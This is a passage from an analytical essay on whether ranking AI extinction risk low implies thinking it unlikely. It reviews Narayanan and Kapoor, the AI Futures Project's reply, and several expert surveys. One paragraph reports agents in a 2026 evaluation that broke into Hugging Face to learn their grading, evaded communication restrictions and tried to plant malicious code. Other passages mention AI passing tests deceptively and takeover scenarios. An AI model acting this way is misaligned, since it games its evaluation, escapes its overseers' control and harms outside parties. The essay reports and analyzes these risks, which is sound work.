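A reader commenting on the 2024 essay pointed out that an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive and set those reasons aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their figures. This fairly assigns the burden of proof in a debate about a licensing law, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

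They also link priority to probability. They write that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would "obviously" be enough to make it a top priority for society. On a cost-benefit calculation, they say, even a 1 percent risk to billions of people would justify vastly more spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. So they largely agree with the critics about anyone who accepts one of these figures.

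They avoid the conclusion themselves by accepting neither. But someone with no view about how likely extinction is has no grounds for ranking it above or below surveillance. Without a probability, extinction is unranked, and ranking it low requires some further reason.

### Rules that people can reasonably reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also rank some policies low because they object to restricting freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. Policymakers have to explain a restriction to the people it burdens, such as companies that rely on openly released models, and a forecaster's hunch is a poor explanation. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recall that many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. The government's justification could convince only people who shared the bill's unstated premises.

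A legislator could privately put the chance of extinction at 20 percent and still vote against licensing because she couldn't justify it to the public. If a critic accepts that explanation, her vote doesn't commit her to any view of how likely extinction is. But the explanation covers only her low ranking of coercive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast licenses with funding for defenses against AI risks, which restricts nobody, so she would need a different reason to vote against the funding.

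### Speculative risks and the asteroid

They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further observation or research. By this definition nuclear war is not speculative, because an analyst's estimate of 10 percent for the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't remove that uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They expect a system that took instructions so literally to fail long before anyone gave it much power. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it.

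Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Without human intervention it was either going to hit or miss, so the 2 percent reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements settled the question.

This example is a poor argument for neglecting a risk, because the astronomers' uncertainty was a reason to keep looking. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $500 million, and that $1 million of telescope time would show for certain whether it was going to hit. Without that information, governments would have to either spend the $500 million or accept the 2 percent risk. If they bought the telescope time first, they would pay for deflection only if the asteroid was going to hit, so they would spend an average of $11 million in total.

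Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself, and they suggest joint studies by researchers with opposing worldviews. So when they call a risk speculative, they have a reason to rank drastic action low and investigation high. However, they also predict that evidence is unlikely to settle differences in worldview, and the more often that is true, the less AI risk resembles the asteroid.

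The label "speculative" doesn't limit the probability either. Let z be the chance that the true risk is zero, and r the risk if it isn't. A person's credence is then

p = (1 − z) × r

If r is 20 percent and z is 50 percent, her credence is 10 percent. With r still at 20 percent, she would have to put z above 93.75 percent to get her credence below 1.25 percent, the limit in the earlier illustration for the middle value of e. So if she ranks extinction low because it is speculative, she must also think that the true risk is very probably zero, or that it would be small even if it were not zero.

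A speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero, can even have a well-founded probability. The 2024 essay said asteroids were the one existential risk people could calculate, and the 2025 essay uses the asteroid YR4 as its example of a speculative risk. Nuclear war is not speculative, but its probability is hard to estimate. The complaint that a risk may turn out to be zero is therefore separate from the complaint that nobody can estimate it.

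Waiting for better evidence may also be more dangerous with AI than with asteroids. An asteroid follows the same path whether or not it is watched, whereas an AI system might behave well in tests and cause harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a system's internals. But they acknowledge in the 2024 essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

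A commenter on that essay added that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, but AI exists only because people build it, and they work on making it controllable as they do so. This makes it hard to say what the risk from AI would be without any safety work. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance because she expects safety work to succeed can't use that figure to argue that the work is unimportant.

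### The AI Futures Project's objection

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It interprets them as suggesting that policymakers should not focus on speculative risks, though it admits that they do not explicitly recommend this. It argues that the category of speculative risks is incoherent, and that neglecting these risks would be a mistake even if the category were coherent.

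Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give both nuclear war and an AI catastrophe a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. For both risks, an unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI risk is harder to estimate than nuclear risk, but not different in kind.

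Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they never claimed nuclear war has a precise probability. They only need to say that its risk is certainly above zero, which is plausible because the weapons exist. This would preserve the distinction, but the distinction still wouldn't be a good guide to priorities. A risk that may be zero can have an average probability of 10 percent, which is far higher than a risk that is certainly above zero but only one in a billion.

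The AI Futures Project also applies Narayanan and Kapoor's standard to the harms they rank above extinction. Nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, and AI might improve it. The objection is weaker for discrimination and surveillance, since AI systems already contribute to both. For other social harms, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on historical precedents, such as the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They can argue that the precedents for extinction are weaker evidence, but they can't dismiss those precedents merely for being imprecise.

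The AI Futures Project illustrates the danger of waiting for certainty with a column the economist Tyler Cowen wrote about the coronavirus on March 3, 2020. Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that thought the worst scenarios unlikely, even if its members couldn't say exactly why. The AI Futures Project sees a similar attitude in the treatment of speculative risks. A single case can't show that such alarms are usually right, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But the group is right that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none.

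In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their position with that of *AI 2027*. They argued that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. That may explain why the debate is so frustrating, but it doesn't answer the objection that an unresolved risk may still deserve a high rank.

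### A ranking that begins with "if"

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay ranks the risks conditionally. If AI is normal technology, it argues, systemic risks such as job losses and democratic backsliding become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". Someone who thinks AI probably won't be a normal technology can accept this claim and still put extinction first. Applying the ranking to policy therefore requires a view about how likely AI is to be normal technology.

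Let c be the probability that AI is a normal technology. Suppose $1 million spent on systemic risks does as much good as averting 100 deaths, whatever AI turns out to be. The same money spent on preventing catastrophe averts 1 death if AI is normal and 1,000 if it isn't. On average it averts

c + 1,000 × (1 − c)

deaths, which is less than 100 only if c is above about 90 percent. If the money would avert 10,000 deaths when AI isn't normal, c has to be above about 99 percent. If it would avert only 200, just over 50 percent is enough.

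Narayanan and Kapoor call their account the "median outcome". Taken literally, this means AI is about as likely to be more disruptive than they describe as it is to be less. That is a claim about probability, but it doesn't establish how likely AI is to be much more disruptive. They may still think AI is far more than 50 percent likely to be a "normal technology", because that term covers a range of outcomes around the median.

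They also judge how likely catastrophe is if AI is normal. It matters less in that world largely because people stay in control. So even if nobody can estimate the risk precisely, they are still committed to thinking that AI will probably be normal and that catastrophe is unlikely if it is. They can hold both views without giving numbers, but they need enough confidence in them to support the ranking.

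In the 2024 essay, they said they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority if they could take the Metaculus forecast of human-machine intelligence parity at face value. They don't, because it defines parity by exam results. Their priorities therefore depend on what they expect from AI, as the critics assume.

### Credences given as a range

A person who won't give a single probability may be willing to give a range. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction between 0.1 and 10 percent. With 8 billion lives at stake and the middle value of e, $1 million spent on preventing extinction averts between 8 and 800 deaths, compared with 100 for the rival, so her ranking depends on her decision rule.

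| Decision rule | Deaths averted by work on extinction | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one cause higher only if it does more good at every probability in the range | 8 to 800 | Neither |
| Use the midpoint of the range, 5.05% | 404 | Extinction |
| Use the geometric mean, 1% | 80 | Rival |
| Count only the good that the money is sure to do | 8 | Rival |
| Prepare for the most dangerous case, 10% | 800 | Extinction |

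The last two rules are both cautious, but they lead to opposite rankings because one guards against wasting money and the other against the worst future. She might also try to minimize her largest possible regret. If she funds extinction work and the risk is 0.1 percent, she averts 92 fewer deaths than she could have. If she funds the rival and the risk is 10 percent, she averts 700 fewer, so this rule also puts extinction first.

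What we can infer from a low ranking also depends on the rule she uses. If she ranks the rival higher only when it does more good at every probability in her range, the whole range must be below 1.25 percent. If she counts only the good that the money is sure to do, only the bottom of the range must be below 1.25 percent, and the top could be 99 percent. The second rule lets her consistently rank extinction low without thinking it unlikely. But she has to apply it to other causes too, and the good that a program to protect social trust is sure to do may also be very small.

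Someone could adopt the middle half of either group's tournament estimates as her own range. With the forecasters' range, from nearly zero to 1 percent, she would rank the rival first under every rule in the table. With the AI experts' range, from 0.25 to 12 percent, her ranking would depend on the rule.

When someone can say which parts of the range are more likely, a related problem is that the average can be far above the most likely value, as it can with tractability. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warned that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the average is about 3.1 percent, which is enough for someone who ranks causes by expected deaths averted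 to put extinction above the rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule for choosing policies has changed slightly. In 2024 they wanted policies that fit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Work that only reduces extinction risk fails this test, however high the top of the range is. The commenter who raised the problem of unreliable estimates also asked, reasonably, whether policies should have to be helpful if the risk is high, too. The robust policies they favored in 2025 are more even-handed, because they must also do no harm if AI turns out not to be a normal technology.

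### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their case against probability estimates. *At a glance*, a guide to their most important essays, includes work from August 2026 and still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. But they still consider the risk worth studying. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan mentioned existential threats among several predictions about AI and called them "all valid things to worry about". He was glad that people were researching them, but expected large effects to take decades, because so much has to happen between an improvement in AI and a change in the world.

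In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a system, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.

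These admissions weaken their argument that a badly behaved system would fail its early tests. The agents did behave badly in a test, but they attacked an outside company while the test was still running. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents also support their view that dangers will emerge gradually, because the public learned about the behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. They are cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep up with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough.

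Kapoor and Narayanan now call for urgent action against AI-driven cyberattacks. They say they can't yet be certain that AI will give attackers the advantage, but they think there is enough evidence that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible. They give no probability when explaining this priority. Their position is close to what the AI Futures Project wanted, because Kapoor and Narayanan recommend acting before the uncertainty is resolved. It also shows that a person can rank a risk high without giving it a probability, if she judges the evidence strong enough.

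They do not extend this urgency to every way AI might escape control. They think safety researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of possible dangers. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and military AI, and defend against each. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is similarly skeptical of talk of doom probabilities but accepts that AI brings real risks, and it calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe.

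Governments can act on a list like this without estimating the total risk of extinction. But if they spend money only on the listed dangers, they assume that the unlisted ones add little to that total. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that errors in our own assessments are often the biggest factor when a risk is improbable but its consequences are huge. They use his point to explain why estimates of AI risk can only be guesses, but it applies equally to a list of known dangers.

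## Do rankings and probability estimates move together when both are measured?

Some surveys have asked people both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how they rank it as a priority. Their results test the critics' inference more directly than budgets or career choices do.

To test whether a person's ranking of a risk reveals how likely they think it is, we need both answers from the same person. Published results mostly give group averages, which can show whether a group worries most about the risks it considers most likely, but not whether the people who rank a risk low are the ones who think it unlikely.

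### A panel of experts on 24 AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

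For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. These answers gave each risk a mean severity and a probability of catastrophe. In a separate question, the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

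The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, followed by misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical countermeasures | Named as a top concern |
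|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not in top five |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% | Not in top five |

The orderings partly agree. Three of the five most severe risks are also among the five most common top concerns. The other two concerns are large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. Two lists of five drawn at random from the 24 risks would share three or more only about 4 percent of the time, so the panel's worries are probably related to its expectations.

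But rankings and probability estimates match only loosely. The panel gave dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the same mean severity, even though it put the chance of causing a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for the first and 16.6 percent for the second. That gap may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. The panel also thought misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic than false information, but gave it no higher a mean severity.

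This can happen because a mean depends on the probability of every outcome. Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic (level 5), a 60 percent chance of being substantial (level 3) and a 20 percent chance of being negligible (level 1). Its mean severity is 3.0. A second risk has a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic, a 20 percent chance of being severe (level 4) and a 70 percent chance of being substantial. Its mean is 3.4, so it ranks higher even though it is half as likely to be catastrophic.

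The scale also gives catastrophes little weight. A substantial harm, which could mean between 1 and 99 deaths, scores 3, while a catastrophe that kills more than a million people scores 5. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is thousands of times worse would rank the risks mainly by their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities would then be much worse than false information, but their mean severities differ by only 0.05.

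None of these figures is an estimate of how likely extinction is. One expert argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cause more than $20 billion of damage a year. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion within five years even if nobody died. An expert could therefore be almost certain that cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe while giving extinction a probability of zero.

### What the experts were ranking

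Saeri and colleagues' expert panel ranked overreliance on AI eighth among its top concerns but only twentieth by mean severity. This gap appeared in what should be a good case for the critics. The experts were asked which risks they were most concerned would cause harm, not where they would spend money, so they had no need to consider tractability.

Part of the mismatch may come from who answered each question. All the experts could choose their top three from the full list of 24 risks, but they estimated severity only for risks within their expertise. On average, they claimed expertise in about eight.

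Some experts explained their choices in writing, and several had considered factors besides likelihood and severity. One, who named overreliance, left out risks that "while highly probable, are likely to be mitigated in the near term", so a risk's absence from this expert's ranking does not mean the expert thought it improbable. Another chose the loss of human control over decisions partly because few people would work on it in the next five years, when it might still be possible to prevent the worst outcomes. A third chose bias, fraud and the loss of a shared reality because they were already happening and did not depend on future breakthroughs.

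Other respondents reasoned as the critics assume. One weighed the likelihood of each risk in the next five years against the scale of the harm, and another named probability and magnitude as the criteria. We can't tell how common either approach was, because the researchers published only a few comments on each risk and chose them partly for clarity.

The experts also thought that practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 percent, but would cut the chance from power centralization by only about two fifths, from 18 to 11 percent. Power centralization was the second most common top concern, while competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. An expert who expected these efforts to happen would have reason to worry more about power centralization, because the efforts would reduce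 that risk less.

Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask about tractability. They didn't specify what the efforts would cost, and different experts may have imagined different policies. Their study therefore can't show which risk the next $1 million would reduce most.

### Whom the panel held responsible

The experts also rated how responsible various groups were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most of them. AI users and other members of the public usually scored 2 or 3, although the experts thought they were the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data also had comparatively low scores.

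One expert objected that regulators are responsible for fraud only in the sense that judges are responsible for crime, since their job is to hold other people to account. This expert rated regulators "minimally responsible".

The panel's ratings for developers and governments were high both for risks it thought fairly likely to end in catastrophe and for those it thought less likely. Who should act therefore seems to be a largely separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. Of the experts who stated their employer, about 9 percent worked for a leading AI company or a government, while 45 percent worked at a university. Many could put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 20 percent and still think dealing with it was mainly someone else's job.

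### What the averages hide

Linking each expert's answers matters a great deal when comparing rankings with probability estimates. On the panel, 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and the average estimate for that risk was 21.5 percent. At most 59 people on the whole panel named it as a top concern, so at least 61 of the 120 did not.

Suppose that exactly 61 of the 120 experts left it out. The average estimate would be about 21.5 percent if those 61 gave a catastrophe no chance and the other 59 put it at about 44 percent, but also if all 120 said 21.5 percent. The critics would be right about all 61 experts in the first case and wrong about all 61 in the second. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, but their paper doesn't compare each expert's concerns with that expert's estimate.

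The experts were also probably more worried than most people. Some had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they specialized in. Specialists tend to give higher estimates than skilled forecasters, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. This affects the size of the estimates more than their order, although the order could be wrong if specialists in some risks overestimate more than specialists in others.

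### Important and hard, but no more valuable

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about both extinction and priorities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the group's October 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

The researchers asked some respondents about the alignment problem as described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that people who build advanced AI will get exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who answered, 41 percent called this a very important problem and another 13 percent said it was among the most important in the field. Thirty-six percent said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21 percent said it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable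 to work on today than other AI problems.

These answers are consistent if the problem's difficulty makes it less tractable, offsetting its importance. The word "today" also allows for Hanson's argument that the work will be more useful later.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 11 percent said the problem was both important and harder than others. The results don't show the exact percentage or how likely those people thought extinction was.

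The answers also depended on what the researchers compared. About 70 percent thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. A person could think this and still rate alignment no more valuable than other problems, because the comparison is with present effort, not with other research. Safety research is also broader than alignment. The survey's examples included policy research and making AI systems easier to interpret, as well as long-term existential risks, so a person could want more safety research without worrying about extinction.

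Survey respondents also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 percent), authoritarian control of populations (73 percent) and economic inequality (71 percent). None of these is about AI escaping human control. But Grace and colleagues warn that their results can't show whether people were concerned about something because it was likely or because it would be disastrous, so the ranking doesn't establish that researchers think loss of control is very unlikely.

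### What the same researchers said about extinction

Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a wider category than extinction alone.

| What they estimated | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
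| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from advances in AI generally, because it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each person saw only one question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that mentioning a particular danger made people think it more likely.

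Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. Someone whose low ranking conflicts with a stated credence of 5 percent might therefore have given a far smaller number if the question had been worded differently.

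In another question, nearly everyone estimated how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, would be if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 58 percent put the chance at 5 percent or more, and 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more. At least 1,255 people answered both this question and the one about safety research. The published totals don't link each person's two answers, but they limit how the answers could be related.

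The survey randomly chose who received the question about safety research, so those respondents were probably similar to the rest. If so, about 42 percent of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. Since 70 percent wanted safety research to have more priority, at least 12 percent must have held both views. By the same reasoning, at least 32 percent put the chance below 10 percent and wanted more priority for safety research. So people can think an extremely bad outcome is fairly unlikely and still want society to do more.

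We can infer less about skeptics from the totals. About 30 percent didn't want more priority for safety research. All of them could be among the 62 percent who put the chance below 10 percent, or nearly all of them could have put it higher. Finding out would require comparing each person's two answers.

### Changes between surveys

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, so we can also check whether priorities and probabilities changed together. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in 2023.

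Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose slightly, but the medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5 and 10 percent. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. If priority simply followed probability, the share wanting more priority should have fallen too.

This is weak evidence, though, because the median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. A few people with very high estimates can shift a mean without changing how most people rank anything. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, though researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

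Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. The invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI risk, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias. But people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so a survey that attracted more of them would have produced higher figures.

### People who already think the danger is high

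In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey before a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. If the critics' inference is right, these respondents should want more work on preventing AI takeover.

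Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI taking over scored −0.14, slightly favoring fewer resources. People using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

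People can think the danger is high and still not want more resources for misaligned AI, one of its best-known causes. They may even rank it first, as someone would who wanted to cut its share of a budget from 60 to 55 percent. Some respondents said they had favored the most neglected problems. Many people at the meeting also thought the field lacked skilled people more than money, which would limit what more funding could do.

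The question's wording affects these estimates too. It asked about extinction and disempowerment without mentioning AI, and one respondent's estimate came mostly from other consequences of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Some may also have counted a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment. If so, part of their 25 percent estimate covered the same problem they wanted to give more resources to.

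The survey's organizers invited people who work on existential risk, and the published answers came only from those who agreed to share them. A critic of the survey noted that, before answering, some had read essays recommending more work on AI-enabled seizures of power. Others may have assumed that the total budget was fixed, so that spending more on one problem meant spending less on another. Because no respondent put the risk below 5 percent, the survey can't show how people who think it very unlikely would have divided the same resources.

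Respondents' preferences varied with how soon they expected artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who saw an even chance of it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. People who expected it sooner also tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in those estimates. Expected timing therefore probably affected their priorities directly, not just through their estimates of the risk. The published results don't show how each person's estimate of the risk related to the resources they wanted for misaligned AI.

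## How can one tell which explanation a person holds?

A survey that records a ranking and a probability still doesn't show what would change the ranking. A critic who can talk to a skeptic can simply ask her. Once he knows whether she is ranking problems for society or tasks for herself, five questions go a long way:

1. Would you move extinction up if you thought it ten times likelier?
2. Would you move it up if researchers showed that a method of preventing it works?
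3. Would you move it up if the people now working on it stopped?
4. Would you support the work if the money were new and took nothing from other causes?
5. Would you object to someone else funding it?

The table gives the answers we should expect from a consistent person who has only one reason for her ranking.

| Her reason | Ten times likelier | A method that works | Others stop | New money | Someone else funds it |
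|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is very unlikely | Moves up | No change | No change | Sees little point | Objects if it wastes shared money |
| No known method works | No change | Moves up | No change | Sees little point | Objects if it wastes shared money |
| The available measures do harm | No change, or down | Moves up if the method is safe | No change | Opposes it | Objects |
| It is someone else's job | No change to her own list | No change to her own list | Moves up if nobody can replace them | Supports it | No objection |
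| Enough people work on it already | Perhaps moves up | Perhaps moves up | Moves up | Sees little point | No objection |
| The causes don't compete | No low ranking to change | No low ranking to change | No low ranking to change | Supports it | No objection |
| It distracts from present harms | Perhaps moves up | Perhaps moves up | No change | Supports it unless it takes attention | Objects |
| Nobody can give a usable probability | Rejects the question | Perhaps moves up | No change | Perhaps supports it | Objects to restrictions on freedom |

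The questions about likelihood and method distinguish the two people in the earlier example, who both preferred a rival cause that averts 100 deaths per $1 million. The first puts extinction at 0.1 percent and assumes that $1 million can remove 1 part in 100,000 of the risk, so she expects the money to avert 80 deaths if spent on extinction. If she thought extinction ten times likelier, the figure would be 800 and she would move it up. Proof that a method this effective exists would not change her ranking, because she already assumes one does. The second puts extinction at 50 percent but thinks $1 million removes only 1 part in 100 million of the risk, so he would keep his ranking even if he were certain of extinction. He would move extinction up if the more effective method were proven, because the money would then avert 40,000 deaths.

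A person who has both doubts can mislead a critic who asks about each one separately. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent and thinks $1 million would reduce that risk by 1 part in 100 million. The money would then avert 0.08 expected deaths. A tenfold rise in probability would increase that to 0.8, and the proven method would increase it to 80. She answers no to both questions, which wrongly suggests that neither doubt affects her ranking. Both changes together would increase the figure to 800, so the critic should also ask about the combination.

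### How likely would it have to be?

Ten is an arbitrary multiple, and for some people it is too small. A better question is how high the chance of extinction would have to be for prevention to be society's very highest priority, which Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. Their five studies, with 2,147 people in the United States and China, covered human extinction from any cause. The median American answer was around 30 percent, while the median American estimate of the actual chance this century was 5 percent.

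A tenfold rise would take someone from 5 to 50 percent, well past that threshold, but it would take someone who starts at 0.1 percent only to 1 percent. If she had the same threshold, she would keep her ranking, and the critic might wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on probability. Asking for her threshold avoids this mistake.

The 30 percent figure is also evidence against critics' assumption that anybody would rank extinction first if its chance were 1 or 2 percent. But 30 percent is the threshold for ranking extinction first, a demanding standard, and the participants already wanted society to devote much more to preventing it. The researchers also found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people considered extinction relative to other issues, so people who say they would rank it higher might not do so.

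Someone who won't estimate the probability of extinction can't be asked to multiply that estimate by ten. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggests asking for two figures instead, belief and plausibility. Belief is how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus how far the evidence counts against it. Suppose one side of a die shows stars, two sides certainly don't, and nobody has seen the other three. The belief that the die will land on stars is 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6. A person who declines to estimate extinction because the evidence is thin should give it low belief and high plausibility. If she also gives it low plausibility, she thinks it unlikely, and her objection to numbers isn't the whole explanation.

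### Reasons that conflict and reasons that combine

A skeptic may say that work on AI extinction distracts from other problems and also deny that causes compete. These claims conflict unless they concern different resources. Asking whether she would still object if new money funded the work usually shows whether they do. If she would, the critic can ask what the work uses up besides money.

A researcher who leaves work on extinction risk to others still wants it done, so she can't consistently oppose everyone who does it. She can still object to particular people, for instance if she wants governments to do the work and distrusts AI companies.

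Some other pairs of explanations conflict even though they sound compatible. Someone who thinks no method works can't consistently say that "enough" people are already trying, since the right number would be close to zero. And someone who says nobody can estimate the risk has no grounds for calling it negligible. She could still say it is below some limit, as an engineer might refuse to predict when a bridge will fail but be sure it will last the winter.

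A person who doubts both that AI extinction is likely and that much can be done about it can rank it low without an extreme view on either question. The claim that such work is a distraction fits with both doubts, since work that achieves little is harder to excuse if it also takes attention from something useful. Someone with any view of the risk can say "It isn't my job" or object to restricting people's freedom.

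### Three cases

Narayanan and Kapoor, who decline to give a probability, have answered more of these questions than most skeptics. They write that a 10 percent chance of extinction would obviously make it a top priority, so their ranking depends on probability. They object to others' restrictions on AI but not to others' research. They don't say whether they would accept a restriction proven to work, or what they would want if today's safety researchers quit.

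The answer differs among AI ethics researchers. Hanna has regretted the attention that extinction gets, so a simple division of labor can't explain her priorities. Maréchal calls the scenario made up, so a higher probability would presumably matter to her, but she hasn't said how high it would have to be. Gebru's remarks about her own specialty and about small, specific tools don't address likelihood. None of the statements discussed earlier shows whether these researchers would object to safety work if its funding couldn't be spent on anything else.

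The *Noema* essay calls extinction extremely unlikely and compares it to an asteroid impact, which implies that extinction would deserve higher priority if it were more likely. The essay doesn't object to research on it. It gives no threshold for raising the priority, and it doesn't discuss whether a proven method would change its conclusion.

Published texts are limited evidence of which explanation a person holds. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments about AI risk made on Lex Fridman's podcast, analyzes only speakers' stated reasoning and warns that it may differ from their private reasons for their opinions. It concludes that the speakers disagree mainly about causes, forecasts and the nature of intelligence, and less about morality. If the same is true of disagreements about rankings, the questions about likelihood and method should matter most.

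### Choice experiments

Researchers can vary the possible reasons and watch what people choose, without relying on anyone's account of herself. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between pairs of options whose features the researchers set at random. For example, a participant might have to fund one of two programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 50% |
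| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
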